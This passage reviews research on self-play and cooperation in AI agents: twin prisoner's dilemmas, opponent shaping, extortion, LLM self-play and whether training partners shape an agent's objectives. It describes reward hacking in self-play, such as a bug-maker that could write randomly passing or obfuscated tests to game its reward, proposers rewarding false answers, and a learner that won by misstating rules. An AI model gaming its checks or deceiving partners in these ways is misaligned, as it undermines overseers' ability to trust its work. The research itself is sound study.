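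Decision theorists disagree about a similar choice. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only the effects of its choice, and should defect because that choice does not affect the copy. According to evidential decision theory, the choice is also evidence of what the copy will do, so the agent should cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that reason in the second way. They predict their own actions along with everything else in their surroundings, so they take into account that similar agents tend to act alike.

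### Copies in the repeated game

Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. Two players who both use it cooperate throughout, and if the game goes on long enough, neither gains by switching. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) found that policy-gradient self-play reliably reached cooperation only when cooperating was also the best choice in a single round, in which case the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

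Other learning algorithms can do better with literal copies. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two players who share one table. For each outcome of the previous round, the table holds an estimate of the long-run reward from cooperating and from defecting, and both players choose the action with the higher estimate. At the start they always defect, but the table overrates cooperation. Training then goes as follows:

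1. Mutual defection earns little, so the estimate for defecting falls until it is below the estimate for cooperating.
2. Both players read the same table, so they switch to cooperating in the same round.
3. After a round of mutual cooperation they at first go back to defecting, but the estimate for this falls too, and eventually they keep cooperating.

The result is a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Without random moves, these copies never see one player cooperate while the other defects, so their experience includes the other player's matching change, which an ordinary policy gradient leaves out. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the result also holds with a small rate of random moves, though it depends on suitable starting values. They warn that pricing programs that learn to cooperate this way would keep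 prices high for customers.

### Half the games against fixed strategies

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate by changing their training partners. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, players scored 1 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player lost 1.

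A learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner did not know which kind of partner it had, but it could work this out from the partner's moves because its network took in the whole game so far.

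The other learner had the same design but its own weights, trained on its own rewards, so it was not a literal copy, and neither learner's update took into account that the other might change in the same way.

Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms. One was an ordinary policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict everything that happened in a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, it simulated the next 15 rounds and shifted the choice towards moves with higher predicted scores.

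With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other, and the result held across ten training runs. When they trained only against another learner, they ended up defecting against each other. They also defected if they were told at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced a learner. The agents that were told this met the same mix of partners as the agents that cooperated, so cooperation required both varied partners and having to find out during the game whom they were playing.

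Recognising an opponent can help an agent cooperate when the opponent is a copy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) trains a policy against its own copy and against random opponents, in games where the policy can see a measure of how different the two players are. The aim is for the policy to cooperate with copies and defect against strangers. A copy changes along with the learner, so learning to cooperate with it raises the learner's reward. Two learners with separate weights do not necessarily change together, which may be why Weis and colleagues' agents defected when they recognised each other.

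### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain their result in three steps, and they tested each step in a separate experiment.

First, varied partners force an agent to adapt within a game. Against a partner that flips a coin every round, always defecting earns 1 point a round on average and always cooperating earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 1 point a round, while always defecting earns 2 points once and then nothing. An agent that meets both has to find out which one it faces and adjust its play. To test this, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against random fixed strategies and then paired it with particular ones. It quickly found the best response within each game.

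An agent that adapts is open to *extortion*, in which another player makes cooperation worthwhile for the agent but keeps the larger share. Suppose the extorter cooperates in three rounds out of four as long as its partner always cooperates, but defects for good once the partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.5 points a round, and the extorter averages 1.25. Over a long game, this unfair deal is still better for the partner than mutual defection, which earns nothing.

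To test whether learners discover extortion, Weis and colleagues froze the agent from the first experiment and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into unfair cooperation. It scored about 0.9 points a round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with the policy-gradient method. Mutual cooperation would have given it less than 1.25.

In the final step, Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extorters from the second experiment against each other. Each agent played in a way that gave the other a higher reward for cooperating, so both cooperated more as the game went on. Training then reinforced this, and cooperation rose from one game to the next.

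The last step was less reliable with the policy-gradient method, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection. Training on the full mix may prevent this, because the games against fixed strategies continue and the agents have to keep adapting. Partway through training on the full mix, learners began their games by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also accounts for the behaviour of the agents that knew whom they faced, which could not be extorted because they had no need to adapt during the game.

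These experiments use a small game with two players and two moves. Each player sees exactly what the other did, and the fixed strategies remember only one round, so a learner can identify such a partner quickly. People and language models can make promises, hide what they have done, or behave well until the stakes rise, and a game with fixed strategies cannot show whether adaptation would still lead to cooperation in those cases. Weis and colleagues did not train a language model, but they suggest that one might learn to cooperate in the same way, since language models adapt to what they read and train on varied material. The experiments also did not vary the share of fixed strategies, so it is unclear how much variety the method needs. It is also unclear whether the agents would keep cooperating once nobody could punish them.

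### Opponent shaping

Weis and colleagues' learners influence each other's learning although nothing in the algorithm tells them to. Earlier methods build this in, and the general name for them is *opponent shaping*. The best known is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner tries to raise its long-run reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ stands for its own weights and θ₂ for the other player's, and it treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

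V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η·∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step of the other player, who is trying to raise its own reward V₂, and η sets the size of the step. This step depends on θ₁, so the agent can steer it by changing its own play. For example, if the agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, the other player's next step will move it towards cooperation. Lauffer and colleagues' manipulators used a similar calculation to steer their Overcooked partners.

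In Foerster and colleagues' repeated game, each player loses 1 point a round when both cooperate and 2 points when both defect. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. The table shows the average reward per round in a separate comparison of the two kinds of learner.

| Players | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
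| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The middle row resembles extortion, since the ordinary learner does better than it would against another ordinary learner but worse than the LOLA agent. A practical drawback of LOLA is that it needs the other player's weights or an estimate of them. In a coin-collecting game where players cooperate by leaving the other player's colour alone, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's weights, and about 60% when they estimated them. *COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA for assuming that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA.

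Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that this false assumption is harmless if the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead. The imagined learner then stays close to the real partner, which resists extortion, and the two agents cooperate. If the agent looks many steps ahead, it plans for a partner that gives in easily. The agents then try to extort each other, and both score badly.

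The same paper introduced the three-step explanation that Weis and colleagues later adopted. Its agents watched other players learn over many games. They extorted ordinary learners and cooperated with each other, but only if training included both kinds of partner. When trained only with each other, they kept defecting. Weis and colleagues simplified this set-up by replacing the ordinary learner, which changes its weights between games, with an agent that adapts during a single game.

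LOLA requires too much computation for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore used Advantage Alignment, which needs less. It reinforces actions that help the other player if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them if the agent has done worse. A language model with seven billion parameters learned to play much like tit-for-tat and scored 2.96 points a round with its copy, close to the score for full cooperation. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

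When Piche and colleagues removed the term that takes the other player into account, the score fell to 1.0, the result of mutual defection. These agents had also trained against past versions of themselves, so that kind of variety did not produce cooperation. This is probably because the past versions of a learner drifting towards defection rarely reward cooperation, whereas some of Weis and colleagues' random strategies do. The two experiments also used very different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

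Piche and colleagues also tested the finished agents by training a new learner against a frozen one, much as Gleave and colleagues had attacked the wrestlers. The new learner could not exploit the frozen agent and learned to cooperate with it. Another learner did find ways to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, in a game of dividing coins. It sometimes won a larger share by misstating the rules.

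### Language models told that they face a copy

A language model may react to being told that it is playing itself, even without any training in the game. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a 20-round game. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. A contributed point returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so each player does best by keeping everything, whatever the other does. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10. An agent that expected its copy to match its choice would therefore contribute everything.

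Half the time, Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing against itself. In fact, GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Some prompts also told the models to prioritise the common good, some told them to prioritise their own score, and others did neither. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts, no longer asked for reasoning and did not repeat the opponent's name every round. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when it was told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

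| Instruction | Experiment | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good | First | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Common good | Second | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Own score | First | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Own score | Second | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models instructed to be selfish became more generous towards a supposed copy, and models instructed to be generous became less so. Most of this effect disappeared with the new prompts, and it reversed for two of the selfish models. Long and Teplica emphasise that some difference remained, but its size and direction evidently depend on the wording of the prompts.

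In a third experiment, four instances of one model played each game, so they were playing copies whether or not the prompt mentioned it. When asked to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it was told about the copies. Being told did not raise its contributions when it was asked to be selfish. For GPT-4o, the differences were not statistically significant.

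*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) asked nine models to play the prisoner's dilemma once and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When given the similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten answers.

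The models that cooperated mostly reasoned that cooperating was best for themselves, and rarely mentioned the good of both players. Many read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning with a number b, the probability that the other player joins in any change of strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the score then changes with the probability of cooperating at a rate of

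−1 − p + b(4 − p).

This is the rate for a player who treats the copy's behaviour as fixed when b = 0, and for one who also accounts for the copy's matching change when b = 1. Full cooperation is stable once b reaches two thirds. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as if b were zero even at 100% similarity, because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence.

The source of the score affected the models' behavior much less. Changing the set of test questions behind the similarity score made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that measured only random noise. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

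## Language models trained against themselves

The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested had never trained with a copy. A language model that does train with one starts with far more knowledge from human writing than a Go program or a simulated wrestler. Researchers therefore use self-play with language models more to improve abilities such as mathematical reasoning or programming than to produce a strong player. They have two copies play a game, have one copy set problems for the other to solve, or have two copies negotiate.

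### Two copies play a game

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small language models on three zero-sum games written out as text. One was tic-tac-toe. Another was Kuhn Poker, a tiny form of poker with three cards, and the third was a simple trading game in which each player values the goods differently. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a game, and one model fills both seats. A prompt describes the position and tells the model which player it is.
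2. At each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move.
3. At the end, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1. A draw counts as 0.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the winner's text more probable, including the reasoning, and the loser's text less probable.

Moving first is an advantage in some games, so the training update compares each result with the recent average for that game and playing position. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A draw, which scores 0, then counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. Without these separate averages, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

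With the averages in place, training on the games improved skills that the games do not seem to involve. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 across eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised it only to 39.7.

Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that appeared in both the games and mathematics. Late in training, the model reasoned case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematical solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, probably because fewer mathematical problems call for it.

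It is less clear how much of this reasoning was new. Three models trained only to predict text gained between 8 and 10.5 points. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained on reasoning problems gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore have partly brought out reasoning that the models could already do but seldom did.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also replaced the copy with fixed opponents. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random moves. Training against either of two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the benchmark scores then levelled off. The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they interpret as learning to exploit one opponent's habits.

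The self-play model, by contrast, kept winning 51–52% of games against itself from 16 steps earlier. The researchers take this as a sign that its opponent remained challenging, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half of such games. The benchmark scores are better evidence that a changing opponent helped.

### More games instead of more opponents

SPIRAL depends on people to invent its games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has language models write them, while copies of one model still play both sides. A "designer" model writes the rules of a game, and an "engineer" model turns them into code. The engineer cannot change the parts of the program that assign rewards or hide information. A model from another family then writes its own version from the same rules, and GAMESMITH rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. Starting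 from SPIRAL's three games, this process added 26 more. Changes to the games' rules, size and notation expanded the collection to 336 variants.

A larger model first played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned to imitate it before training by self-play. The table compares average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks for the new collection and SPIRAL's three games, using the same amount of imitation data.

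| Model | Before | Three games, imitation | Three games, then self-play | GameSmith, imitation | GameSmith, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

More varied games helped every model, but most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play another 2.4. The gain from self-play depended on a new method that estimates each game's average result by sharing information between related games. With SPIRAL's method on the same collection of games, self-play added only 0.2 points.

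The variety of games mattered more than the number played. With the amount of data held constant, the average score after imitation rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the score hardly improved beyond about 1,000 recorded games. The benefit of variety here resembles that of training in many different Overcooked kitchens.

Mistral-Nemo, however, scored 53.7 after imitating the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, well above its best score from training on games.

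### One copy sets problems for the other

A game has fixed rules, but a language model can also invent its own tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on short programs that it wrote itself:

1. As the *proposer*, the model writes a program and an input. Its prompt shows some of its earlier tasks and asks for something different.
2. Python runs the program to find the output. Programs that fail do not become tasks.
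3. As the *solver*, the same model has to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself.
4. Python checks the answer, and the solver earns a reward if it is right.
5. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It earns nothing if all or none succeed, and 1 − s otherwise.

A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The formula gives the highest rewards for tasks the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

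Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they trained only on programming tasks. On the combined average for mathematics and coding, the method outperformed earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

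*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* points out that this approach is limited, because someone who only used a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but not what people have built with it. The paper therefore sets its tasks in real software projects. One copy of the model introduces a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would catch it. The other copy is told which tests have changed and has to repair the code. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the bug and fail after it, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The code left by a failed repair can serve as a new bug.

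This training raised a model's success rate by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems. It also did better than training on the same projects with bug descriptions and tests written by people.

A model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play runs improved less than one that kept making new bugs. However, rewarding the bug-maker for the difficulty of its bugs worked hardly any better than rewarding it for every valid bug. The benefit seems to have come much more from having new bugs and learning to make them than from competition between the two roles.

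### Copies that negotiate

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used one game to compare cooperation with competition. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which they value differently. They exchange messages and then each submits a private claim. If the claims do not fit together, both players score zero. If player one's items are worth X and player two's are worth Y, player one's reward is

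X + λY,

and player two's is Y + λX. With λ = 0, each player cares only about their own points, although both still need a deal. With λ = 1 they share all points, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games per round. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average, for up to ten rounds. They then recruited 60 people to play with the models in the first two versions of the game. The highest possible average score between copies was 7.5 points when players kept their own points and 15 when they shared them.

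| Reward | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Shared points | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Self-play therefore helped with human partners even in the cooperative game, although copies in Hanabi had developed codes that strangers could not follow. But the models mostly learned to finish the game. Copies playing for their own points reached a valid deal in 6.8% of games before training and 96.4% afterwards. With people, the rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Among games that ended in a deal, scores with people did not improve over the rounds. In about half of the games with people, at least one player could still have scored higher without lowering the other's score.

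Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human games worked about as well as self-play, with far less training. The model scored 4.8 when playing with people after fine-tuning on 300 human games, compared with 4.9 after self-play alone. Adding two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning on human games raised its score to 5.7.

Self-play worked worst in the zero-sum version of the game, although its theoretical guarantee covers games of this kind. The models learned to make deals with their copies but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials they often failed to reach a deal with people. A player should refuse a losing deal, because refusing scores zero. The models may not have learned this because the training examples also included even deals that scored zero. In any case, training a model to copy the better half of its own games does not necessarily produce the unbeatable policy that the guarantee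 requires.

Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the other versions worked so well. Ten rounds may be too few for private habits to develop. A pretrained model may also act a little like a population, because it has learned from many people's writing.

### Problems that are hard but teach nothing

The proposer earns the most reward when the solver sometimes succeeds, so the two do not play a zero-sum game. In the conference slides *Position*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such training "Not Real Self-Play" and compare it to an automatic curriculum. A better proposer does not necessarily produce a better solver.

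The appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* shows how a proposer could win without teaching anything. Its bug-maker loses 0.8 if all or none of eight repair attempts succeed, and otherwise earns 1 − 1.8s. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8,

which is highest when p is about a quarter. The bug-maker can reach this target directly by writing a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. Whatever the solver does, it succeeds about a quarter of the time and learns nothing.

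Banning random tests does not solve the problem, because the bug-maker can write a test that computes a number from the text of the submitted code and passes or fails accordingly. The result looks random but is always the same for the same code. If the bug-maker cannot write or change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code until nobody can find the failure.

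A proposer with fewer options could still keep adjusting one kind of difficulty. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves and never set any other kind of problem. The appendix calls this a "tunnel-vision" strategy. It presents both strategies as theoretical, and notes that even a very capable proposer may not find them if it does not understand its own training.

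Researchers have seen milder forms in practice. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the proposer in Absolute Zero tended to write programs that return their input unchanged. When the Self-play SWE-RL model was told only to add bugs, it made one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove large pieces of code, or to undo past changes to the project, worked better.

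Liu, Qi and colleagues explain such failures with a measure of *learnable information*. Suppose a model of limited size and computing time has to compress the training data X. The total length of the compressed data is

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of a description of the patterns the model uses, and the other term is the space needed for everything that those patterns do not predict. In the shortest possible version, |P| measures what the data can teach. A list of simple sums needs only a short description. So does a list of random digits, because it has no patterns to describe, though almost all of it remains unpredicted. Useful data lies between these extremes, and where it lies depends on the learner.

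A model can learn from its own output because setting a problem can be easier than solving it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore challenge a solver even when both use the same weights. Progress stops if the solver improves and the proposer does not, or if the problems become so hard that the solver cannot distinguish them from noise. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend passing the solver's improvements on to the proposer, increasing the model's size or thinking time during training, and bringing in outside material. Their measurements on three types of programming task show that learnable information rises and falls between rounds instead of growing steadily. These measurements support their diagnosis but do not test the remedies.

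### Training without an outside check

A proposer that writes both the questions and their answers can win by supplying wrong answers. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Search Self-play*, where they trained a model to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer starts with a known answer, searches for related facts and writes a question. Its reward is higher when the solver finds the answer less often, so it would do best with questions whose answers are false or ambiguous.

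The researchers therefore added a test. Before the solver searches for the answer, it has to answer the question from the documents that the proposer found, and the program discards the question if the solver fails. Some flawed questions could still pass. For example, a proposer that had found five biographies could generate the question "Who was born first?", which is easy to answer from those five but meaningless in a search of the whole collection. Mixing four unrelated documents into the test discouraged such questions.

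The table shows the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on three sets of general questions and four sets that require several facts.

| Training | General questions | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Self-play without the test | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Self-play with the test | 60.0% | 41.6% |

Without the test, self-play brought almost no improvement. The same model performs it, so the test is not fully independent, but the answer and the documents come from outside the model.

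Liu, Qi and colleagues cite several other systems whose performance peaks early and then declines, and some that avoid this only because researchers regularly add correct answers from outside. Without those answers, a model can reward its own mistakes as if they were correct, which they call "self-delusion". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They find that training on a model's own output works in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, but degrades where they can't.

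### Language that drifts or narrows

Models trained by self-play can drift away from human language even when their results are checked externally. As in Hanabi, two copies can score well with a private code, which can be shorter than English if it only has to serve one game. The appendix to the Self-play SWE-RL paper mentions earlier experiments in which agents invented such codes, and compares the agents to software teams whose acronyms outsiders cannot understand. It concludes that self-play can build technical skill but should not be used to improve a model's natural language without continued contact with human writing. The same concern led the Diplomacy researchers to use a human anchor. Self-play SWE-RL mostly avoids the problem because its bug-maker describes bugs with tests instead of sentences.

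Language can also become repetitive while remaining readable. In Liao and colleagues' negotiation experiments, conversations between copies playing for their own points became shorter and used fewer different words. Long arguments often ended without a deal, so the training filter probably removed them. When the copies shared their points, conversations grew longer and the vocabulary did not shrink, apparently because both players gained by explaining what they wanted. The narrowing therefore depends on what the game rewards, not only on talking to a copy.

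After self-play, the models' false or contradictory messages fell from 27% to 6% in games where each model played for its own points, whereas an earlier study of the same game had found more deception.

### Is self-play too narrow?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play had interested him because it lets models train using computing power without any data. But he considered the traditional form, in which agents compete against one another, "too narrow" and good only for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought self-play was now used in related methods, such as debate or having one model look for mistakes in another's work.

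The experiments support only part of this. SPIRAL's models improved in mathematics, which is not on Sutskever's list, by playing games with no mathematical problems in them. Negotiation is on the list, but Liao and colleagues' models learned to follow the rules of the game rather than to bargain better. However, a single game seems to teach a limited range of skills. At Pig Dice, a game of chance, a SPIRAL model trained only on the trading game won 1.1% of games against the other specialists, while the one trained only on poker won 91.7%. GameSmith's results improved with more families of games, which also suggests that a single game teaches a limited range of skills.

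Sutskever also said that language models are so alike because they are pre-trained on the same data, and that competition can make agents more different from one another. If several agents work on one problem and can see what the others are doing, each has a reason to try something else. AlphaStar's league exploiters had a similar incentive to find new strategies.

Competition between two copies has not reliably had this effect. The bug-maker made trivial changes until researchers gave it better instructions, and Absolute Zero has to prompt its model for tasks unlike the earlier ones. Copies that negotiated for their own points came to sound more alike. But none of these set-ups rewards an agent for taking an approach the others have missed, so they do not test Sutskever's proposal directly.

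These studies also do not compare a population of language models with a single one. SPIRAL replaced the learner's copy with one fixed opponent at a time. Lu and colleagues compared a proposer that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. The solver averaged 49.5% with the learning proposer and 44.2% with the fixed one, whose questions it soon answered about 90% of the time. Both experiments show the value of a partner that changes, but the changing partner in each was a copy of the learner.

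## How training partners affect an agent's objectives

Weis and colleagues trained agents with a mix of partners, and the agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although each agent's reward was only its own score. The agents may have come to give some weight to their partners' scores, or they may only have learned that cooperating raised their own. Their moves during training fit both explanations.

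Training partners can change an agent's *skill*, which is how well it achieves its objective, and its *behaviour towards others*, such as yielding, bluffing and punishing. They might also change the objective itself. Different objectives can produce the same behaviour. For example, two drivers may both give way at a junction, one to avoid a fine and the other to spare people a wait. Their behaviour would differ if nobody were issuing fines.

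Researchers can measure an agent's skill by giving it new tasks and opponents, and its behaviour towards others by pairing it with many different partners. To find its objective, they need a situation in which two possible objectives would lead to different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. In one example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. Both objectives earn the same score if the coin is always at the right-hand end, so researchers can tell them apart only by moving the coin.

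For the prisoner's dilemma, a comparable test would use a partner that cannot retaliate. An agent that then defects was probably pursuing its own score. An agent that keeps cooperating may value its partner's score, or it may have a habit that it had no reason to drop during training. A further test could help distinguish these by offering the agent an unfamiliar way to help, which a habit would not cover.

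### Would AlphaZero learn kindness?

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have disagreed about whether training with other agents is enough to teach an agent to care about others. One side uses the example of AlphaZero, which trained only with its own copies. They argue that training with other agents would have taught it to predict them better but not to be kind, because a drive to be kind has to be part of the reward, not just of what the agent knows about the world. Similarly, people who grow up around pocket calculators learn to use and repair them without becoming deeply attached to them.

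The other side replies that a zero-sum game is the wrong test, because AlphaZero can win only if its opponent loses. In a different game, some agents might try to win at Go while others try to finish with a smiley face of black stones on a white background. These goals do not directly oppose each other, so an agent would learn what the others want and look for ways to reach its own goal that also let them reach theirs.

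The sceptic answers that the agent can anticipate other players' moves without accommodating their wishes, and has no reason to accommodate them unless they can retaliate. Shared interests do not require kindness either. Craft brewers and their yeast interact repeatedly and both benefit, but brewers can look after the yeast purely for the sake of the beer.

A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that helping a partner costs the agent c and gives the partner g. With probability p, the partner later returns a favour worth b. If the agent's reward also counts the partner's gain with weight w, helping pays when

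p·b + w·g > c.

If c = 1, b = g = 3 and w = 0, helping is worthwhile only if p, the chance that the partner returns the favour, is more than a third. With w = 0.4, helping is worthwhile even if the partner never returns it. Shared interests can raise p, as they do for the brewer, but they leave w at zero. Weis and colleagues' results fit this account, since agents that trained knowing whom they faced learned to defect. Cooperation in their experiments seems to have depended on how the other player would respond.

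However, the calculation only gives the best action for a given reward. An agent trained with w = 0 could still learn a general habit of helping, and one trained with w = 0.4 could learn to please whoever measures g. So the sceptic is probably right that training alongside others does not by itself give an agent a reason to value them for their own sake, but rewarding kindness does not guarantee that the agent's objective will be kind.

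The sceptic mentions two other ways kindness might arise. A language model might learn it by imitating people, who are sometimes kind, though the sceptic takes no position on this. Or a process like evolution might find a reward function that includes kindness. The sceptic considers this a serious argument but doubts anyone will run such a process, because it would mean repeating expensive training many times when people can write reward functions themselves. Human social instincts may be harder to write down than a game score, because points in a video game come from outside the player, whereas distress at a friend's injury depends on what a person believes about the friend.

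Developers have begun to reward good conduct directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) describe how OpenAI used realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, which improved results on several alignment tests. Their own version, run for 100 training steps on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, also improved the model's conduct in areas outside the training data and made it harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models and suspect that their training data was not good enough or that newer models had less room to improve. Even the successful result is evidence about behaviour rather than objectives, because a model whose only objective was to please its examiner could pass the same tests.

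### Competition as a source of values

*An observation on self-play* recounts a 2017 talk in which Sutskever suggested that human ancestors became intelligent by competing for standing in their tribes. In his account, once other people were a greater threat than lions, a little more intelligence gave an individual an advantage, and each gain meant that everyone else needed to be smarter to compete. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported this theory. He saw self-play as the equivalent in AI and thought it might lead sufficiently capable agents living in a society to develop language, social skill and an understanding of other minds.

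The theory is mainly about skill, but the essay also raises a concern about objectives. Because self-play has no natural end point, models might adopt winning at all costs as their goal. Nothing in a zero-sum reward discourages this, and the hide-and-seek agents exploited flaws in the simulator to win. But their skills barely transferred to other tasks, so they are weak evidence that such a goal would extend beyond the game. The concern is more plausible for language models, whose skills transferred from simple games to mathematics.

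Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that competition can also produce values that people would recognise. He was responding to the fear that many AI systems competing for resources would lose every value that does not help them spread. He pointed out that humans evolved through this kind of competition, and that they have friendship and love because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Even anger and envy serve cooperation, since they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

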